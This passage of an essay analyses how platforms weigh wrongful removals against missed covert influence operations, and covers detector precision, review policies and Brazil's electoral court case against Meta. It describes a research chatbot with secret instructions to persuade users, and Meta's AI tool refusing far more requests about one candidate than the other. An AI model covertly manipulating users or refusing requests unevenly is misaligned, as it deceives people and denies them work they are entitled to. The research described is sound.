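| Covert accounts | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Genuine campaigners | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 940,000 | 1% | 9,400 |

The detector flags 9,000 accounts correctly and 19,400 wrongly, so its precision is 0.32, far below a bar of 0.9 and also below 0.5. Removing every flagged account would make sense only if missing a covert account were more than twice as bad as removing a genuine one.

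Campaigners make up 5 percent of the genuine accounts but receive 52 percent of the wrongful flags. The company could truthfully say that its detector wrongly flags only 2 percent of genuine users, and few readers would guess that the figure for campaigners is 20 percent. The 20 percent is invented but plausible, since the classifier that Vargas and colleagues tested flagged at least a fifth of the legitimate activity it judged when tested on unfamiliar campaigns.

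To raise the probability that a flagged account is covert from 32 percent to the required 90 percent, the company needs a further sign that is about 19 times as common among flagged covert accounts as among flagged genuine ones. Another shared hashtag won't be enough, but fifty accounts on one phone might be.

### What does a missed operation cost?

If a company wrongly removes the tenants' union, the council member counting posts about the rent cap sees 500 supporters too few. If it misses the contractor, she sees 500 too many. The two errors distort her information about equally, which would put the threshold near 0.5. Any case for a higher or lower threshold has to rest on other consequences.

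Few people reacted to the Philippine marketing firm's comments or to the tweets that Twitter disclosed in 2022, which suggests that missing an operation often does little harm. But exposed operations may be clumsier than those that go undetected, and some, perhaps including the data center accounts on X, had little reach because a company removed them early, so their low reach doesn't show that the removals were unnecessary.

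A company can see how many people view a network's posts, so while almost nobody views them, it can take time to collect more evidence at little risk.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured covert persuasion more directly. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

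Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as votes on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden campaign may have had no effect on that question.

In the hidden campaign, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The message also had little effect on those who did encounter it. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Some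 people seem to have noticed the campaign, because the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

All this concerns a chatbot that one person talks to in private. The contractor's 500 accounts persuade mainly by looking like a crowd, which the experiment didn't test. I think one lesson still applies. A message has to reach people and hold their attention before it can change their minds, and a ten-word reply under somebody else's post rarely does both.

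Even a small effect could matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. In a city with 100,000 voters, a 1-point shift among all of them would move 1,000 votes. An operation that reached only 2,000 of them, with the same effect on each, would move about 20.

Covert operations also do harm beyond persuading people. Covert accounts harass dissidents, and a fake network that attaches itself to a real cause gives the cause's opponents a way to discredit it, as the "Resisters" Page did in Washington. In Romania, a national vote was annulled after a suspected operation was discovered late. Missing an operation therefore usually does little harm but occasionally does a great deal, and a company needs to watch for the rare serious case.

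### What does a wrongful removal cost?

When a platform wrongly removes a campaign, its members lose their contacts and archive as well as their posts, and some will be afraid to join the next one. These harms fall on people who did nothing wrong, and many people would consider that worse than an equal harm the platform merely failed to prevent.

The harm from taking an account offline depends heavily on timing. The No Kings account was offline for about 90 minutes on the afternoon of a national protest. The same outage on a quiet day would have done the coalition little harm. The tenants' union has even less room for delay, because all its posts go out between 6 and 7 pm on the day before the vote. If its page came back at 8 pm, the union would have missed its campaign.

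Suppose that wrongly removing the union is three times as bad as missing a fake campaign of the same size on a quiet day, and thirty times as bad on the eve of the vote. The bar for removal then rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. But the contractor's posts also do the most damage on the eve of the vote, when nobody has time to expose them. If both harms grow tenfold, the bar stays at 0.75.

Whether wrongly blocking real posts or missing fake ones becomes more harmful at the peak of a campaign depends on the case. The union has spent months preparing for one hour, while the contractor can sell his client another hour next month. A council member who doubts the posts she sees can discount them or ask around, but she can't count posts that never appeared. For a local campaign, this suggests requiring stronger evidence before blocking posts at the peak. In a national election with evidence of a large,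 well-hidden operation, it could be better to require less.

### When "fake" becomes an accusation

Wrongly labeling a movement fake can hurt its members well beyond the site, because governments already use the same accusation against their critics.

In December 2020, the unions of India's protesting farmers lost their Facebook Page for a few hours. The farmers were still protesting in February 2021, when the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg shared a toolkit supporting them. It listed hashtags and times to post, and suggested contacting officials and gathering near Indian embassies. It would have seemed an ordinary campaign document to the tenants' union. Delhi police opened a sedition and conspiracy case against the people who wrote it, and alleged that a Canadian group sympathetic to Sikh separatism was behind the toolkit. On February 13 they arrested Disha Ravi, a climate campaigner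 in her early twenties from Bengaluru, for helping to edit it.

A judge granted her bail ten days later, calling the evidence "scanty and sketchy" and finding that editing a harmless toolkit was not an offense. Bail is not an acquittal, but the judge distinguished a plan to post at the same time from a plan to commit a crime, which the police had treated as the same thing.

Supporters of the government also appeared to coordinate. After the pop star Rihanna tweeted about the farmers, Indian celebrities responded under the hashtag #IndiaTogether, and the actor Akshay Kumar and the badminton player Saina Nehwal posted the same text. Identical posts were no better evidence of a sinister plot among the government's supporters than among the farmers' supporters.

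The dispute over #SOSCuba is less clear-cut because some of the accounts may well have been fake. Cubans and emigrants used the hashtag in July 2021 to ask for help with the pandemic, and it spread further when thousands of people protested across the island on July 11. Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, blamed a campaign financed from the United States that used automated accounts. A Spanish analyst, Julián Macías Tovar, had reported that some accounts were new and that others posted faster than a person could.

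Even if he was right about all those accounts, that doesn't show the protests were fake. People filled the streets of dozens of towns, and rights groups later counted more than a thousand detentions. He went from calling some accounts fake to calling the movement fake, as American politicians and investors did with opposition to data centers.

The authorities also restricted internet access during the protests, which would have distorted any measurement of who was using the hashtag. A government can make a domestic protest look foreign by cutting off its own citizens. Suppose 2,000 accounts in Cuba and 3,000 abroad are posting, so 60 percent are abroad. If the restrictions silence all but 200 of the accounts in Cuba, the foreign share rises to 94 percent, although nobody abroad has done anything new.

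A company's verdict on whether a network is fake would carry more weight than a government minister's, because people assume the company has seen the private records, so its mistakes would also do more harm. But a company that never called any network fake would help governments that run fake networks. In early 2023 Meta removed several hundred fake accounts and Pages that it linked to the Cuban government, which had used them to praise itself and disparage its critics.

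### What Meta reports about its errors

Meta's threat reports don't include wrongful removals of networks, but the company publishes an error rate for posts and other content. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said that less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted was wrongly removed. It counted "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1 percent of even 200 billion would be 200 million mistakes.

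Meta's 90 percent precision does not show that its removals meet a bar of 0.9, because precision is an average over all removals and the bar applies to each one. Suppose a company makes 100 removals, 80 with 99 percent confidence and 20 with 54 percent. Its average precision is 90 percent, but 20 of the removals fall far short of the bar. Spam is easier to recognize than political campaigns, so those 20 probably include a disproportionate share of campaigns.

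The figures also cover content, not accounts. Meta judges correctness by its own policies, so removing something that a policy wrongly forbids still counts as correct.

Meanwhile, Meta is shifting reviews from people to large language models. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Wallace, the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90 percent in some categories of violation by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that the models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. Some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

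Making 13 percent fewer errors is a gain if the result holds for campaigns. If human reviewers get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. But models are cheap to run, so a company may review more cases. At the models' error rate, 1,200 cases would produce about 104 mistakes, more than the 100 the human reviewers made.

Models may also repeat their mistakes more consistently than people do. If ten reviewers each see one page from a protest movement, some will recognize it and others won't, but a single model that misreads such pages could misread all ten at once. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that Wallace quotes, wrote that relying mainly on automated and crowdsourced oversight during an election "remains an untested proposition."

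In December 2025, Meta said it would keep human expertise for "the most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement," and those ought to include deciding whether a political campaign is genuine.

### Review before removal

Human review is the obvious remedy for a detector with 32 percent precision, but the reviewers would have to be very accurate. Suppose a reviewer on the invented site examines all 28,400 flagged accounts and correctly judges nine in ten of both the covert and the genuine ones. She confirms 8,100 covert accounts and wrongly confirms 1,940 genuine ones. This raises precision to 81 percent, still short of 90 percent.

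The company could instead require two reviewers to agree. If their mistakes are independent, they remove only 194 genuine accounts, and precision reaches 97 percent. However, this rule leaves more covert accounts in place. The last three columns of the table add up the harm from both kinds of error, counting each error of the less serious kind as one unit.

| Policy | Genuine accounts removed | Covert accounts missed | Cost if wrongful removal is 9 times worse | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if missing is 9 times worse |
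| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Remove every flagged account | 19,400 | 1,000 | 175,600 | 20,400 | 28,400 |
| Remove if one reviewer agrees | 1,940 | 1,900 | 19,360 | 3,840 | 19,040 |
| Remove if two reviewers agree | 194 | 2,710 | 4,456 | 2,904 | 24,584 |

If wrongful removal is nine times worse than missing a covert account, using a single reviewer does more harm than leaving every flagged account up. Two reviewers are the best choice in that case, and also when the errors are equally bad. One reviewer is best only if missing a covert account is much worse. Removing every flagged account without review is never the best policy in these comparisons, so a company can reject it without settling how to weigh the two errors.

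The calculation leaves out the time spent reviewing. At ten minutes an account, one pass takes about 4,700 hours, which a large company can afford. Making the reviews independent is harder. Two reviewers who see the same summary, headed "suspected coordinated network", are likely to make the same mistake, and so are two copies of one language model. The second reviewer should see different evidence, or at least not know what the first decided.

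### Appeals and smaller penalties

Appeals correct mistakes after the damage has started, so their value depends on speed. Fast appeals also help catch fakes, because they lower the confidence needed for removal. If a fast appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful removal from nine times that of a missed operation to twice, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.67, and the company can act sooner against the contractor without treating the union any worse.

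Appeals help least for people who can't safely identify themselves or who don't see the notice until morning. A company that measures error only by successful appeals will overlook both groups.

Weaker evidence can also justify a milder penalty, because slowing an account down for an hour harms a genuine user much less than suspending it. But companies find milder penalties easier to hide. If a campaign's posts disappear from search results, its organizers may never learn why the posts are doing badly, and they can't appeal a penalty they don't know about.

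Companies can also choose smaller targets, as Meta's December 2025 policy allows when an operation has co-opted a genuine community. The decision rule supports this. Suppose 40 of the 500 members of a tenants' group are covert accounts. A company may be 99 percent sure that the group contains an operation, but the chance that any one member belongs to it is only 8 percent. Removing the whole group would wrongly remove 460 genuine members, so the company needs evidence about each account it removes.

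Leaving the community up is also risky, because the operators may have built its audience and chosen its moderators, and they can rejoin under new names. Telling the remaining members what happened would help, since they are best placed to notice if it happens again.

### Brazil's electoral court

In Brazil, a court made some of these choices for Meta. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro were heading for a runoff on October 25, 2026. According to Wallace, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) on October 10 that Meta's algorithms and AI tools favored Bolsonaro. On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Richter (2026), in *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*, reports that all seven judges upheld the order the next day, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day Meta disobeyed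 it.

Meta denied any bias, citing worldwide technical faults, anti-fraud measures and a loophole in its image generator, according to ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026). The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo had obtained internal messages in which employees acknowledged that Lula's campaign could not pay to promote certain posts, although engineers blamed system failures.

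The court's 17 orders, set out in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, addressed both kinds of error. Meta had to stop reducing the distribution of political content about any candidate, except where the law allowed it. It had to reverse mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account and have people review restrictions on the candidates' accounts. It also had to finish investigating 255 profiles that the campaign called inauthentic, and take down advertisements from people with no legal right to run them. If the court had only limited removals, it would have protected the contractor as well as the union.

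Savarese (2026), in *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*, reports that Meta told the court people would review any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. That is quick by the industry's standards, but the tenants' entire campaign took less than two hours.

The TSE found that Meta had lifted the mistaken restrictions on the advertising account and delivered the promotion the campaign had paid for. Meta investigated the 255 profiles, but after the deadline. It complied only partly with the order on human review, and it supported its claim of equal distribution with general statements. Meta's own data showed that, before corrections, its AI tool had refused 24.7 percent of requests about one candidate and 98.1 percent of requests about the other.

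In November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (Emerenciano, 2026, *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais*), roughly $1.5 million, or about four minutes of Meta's revenue last year. The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and a million a day for six, the doubled rate that *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (MercoPress, 2026) had described as the next step. The court said it fined Meta for delay, incomplete compliance and opaque answers, some of them in a foreign language. It did not find that Meta had meant to favor anyone, and could not have established that in so fast a procedure.

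A court can check equal treatment more easily than correct treatment, because it can compare two candidates without deciding what each deserved. The judges accepted that Meta would keep joint posts out of its recommendations, since the restriction applied identically to both campaigns. But a comparison doesn't catch a mistake that hurts everyone equally, and a tenants' union may have no obvious opponent to compare itself with.

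Smaller groups in Brazil had to go to other courts. Agência Brasil's *Justiça Federal manda Meta restabelecer contas estudantis do RS* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered Meta to restore accounts belonging to student organizations in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. Meta had blocked them after they called students to assemblies, a situation much closer to the tenants' than a presidential campaign is. Maia's *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes* (2026) reports that on October 21 federal prosecutors sued over a wider set of removals affecting students, journalists and social movements, and asked for the accounts to be restored immediately. The prosecutors also cited more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation and asked for human review, according to Nery's *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral* (2026).

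Lawsuits like these are safe only if the courts that hear them can be trusted, because a state that can order a company to restore a movement's accounts can usually order it to remove them too. In 2021, during the farmers' protest, India's government ordered Twitter to block more than a thousand accounts, and Twitter complied in part.

The prosecutors also asked for a fine of 500,000 reais per account if Meta disobeys a court order to correct a mistake. A company normally pays almost nothing for a wrongful removal, while a missed foreign operation can bring hearings and bad headlines, so it is likely to remove accounts on weaker evidence than the public would want. Fining it 500,000 reais for every wrongful removal would make it too cautious. If a missed covert account cost it 10,000 reais, for example, it would need to be 98 percent sure that an account was covert before removing it. Because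 the proposed fine applies only when Meta disobeys a court, it gives the company a reason to fix errors quickly without making it afraid to act.
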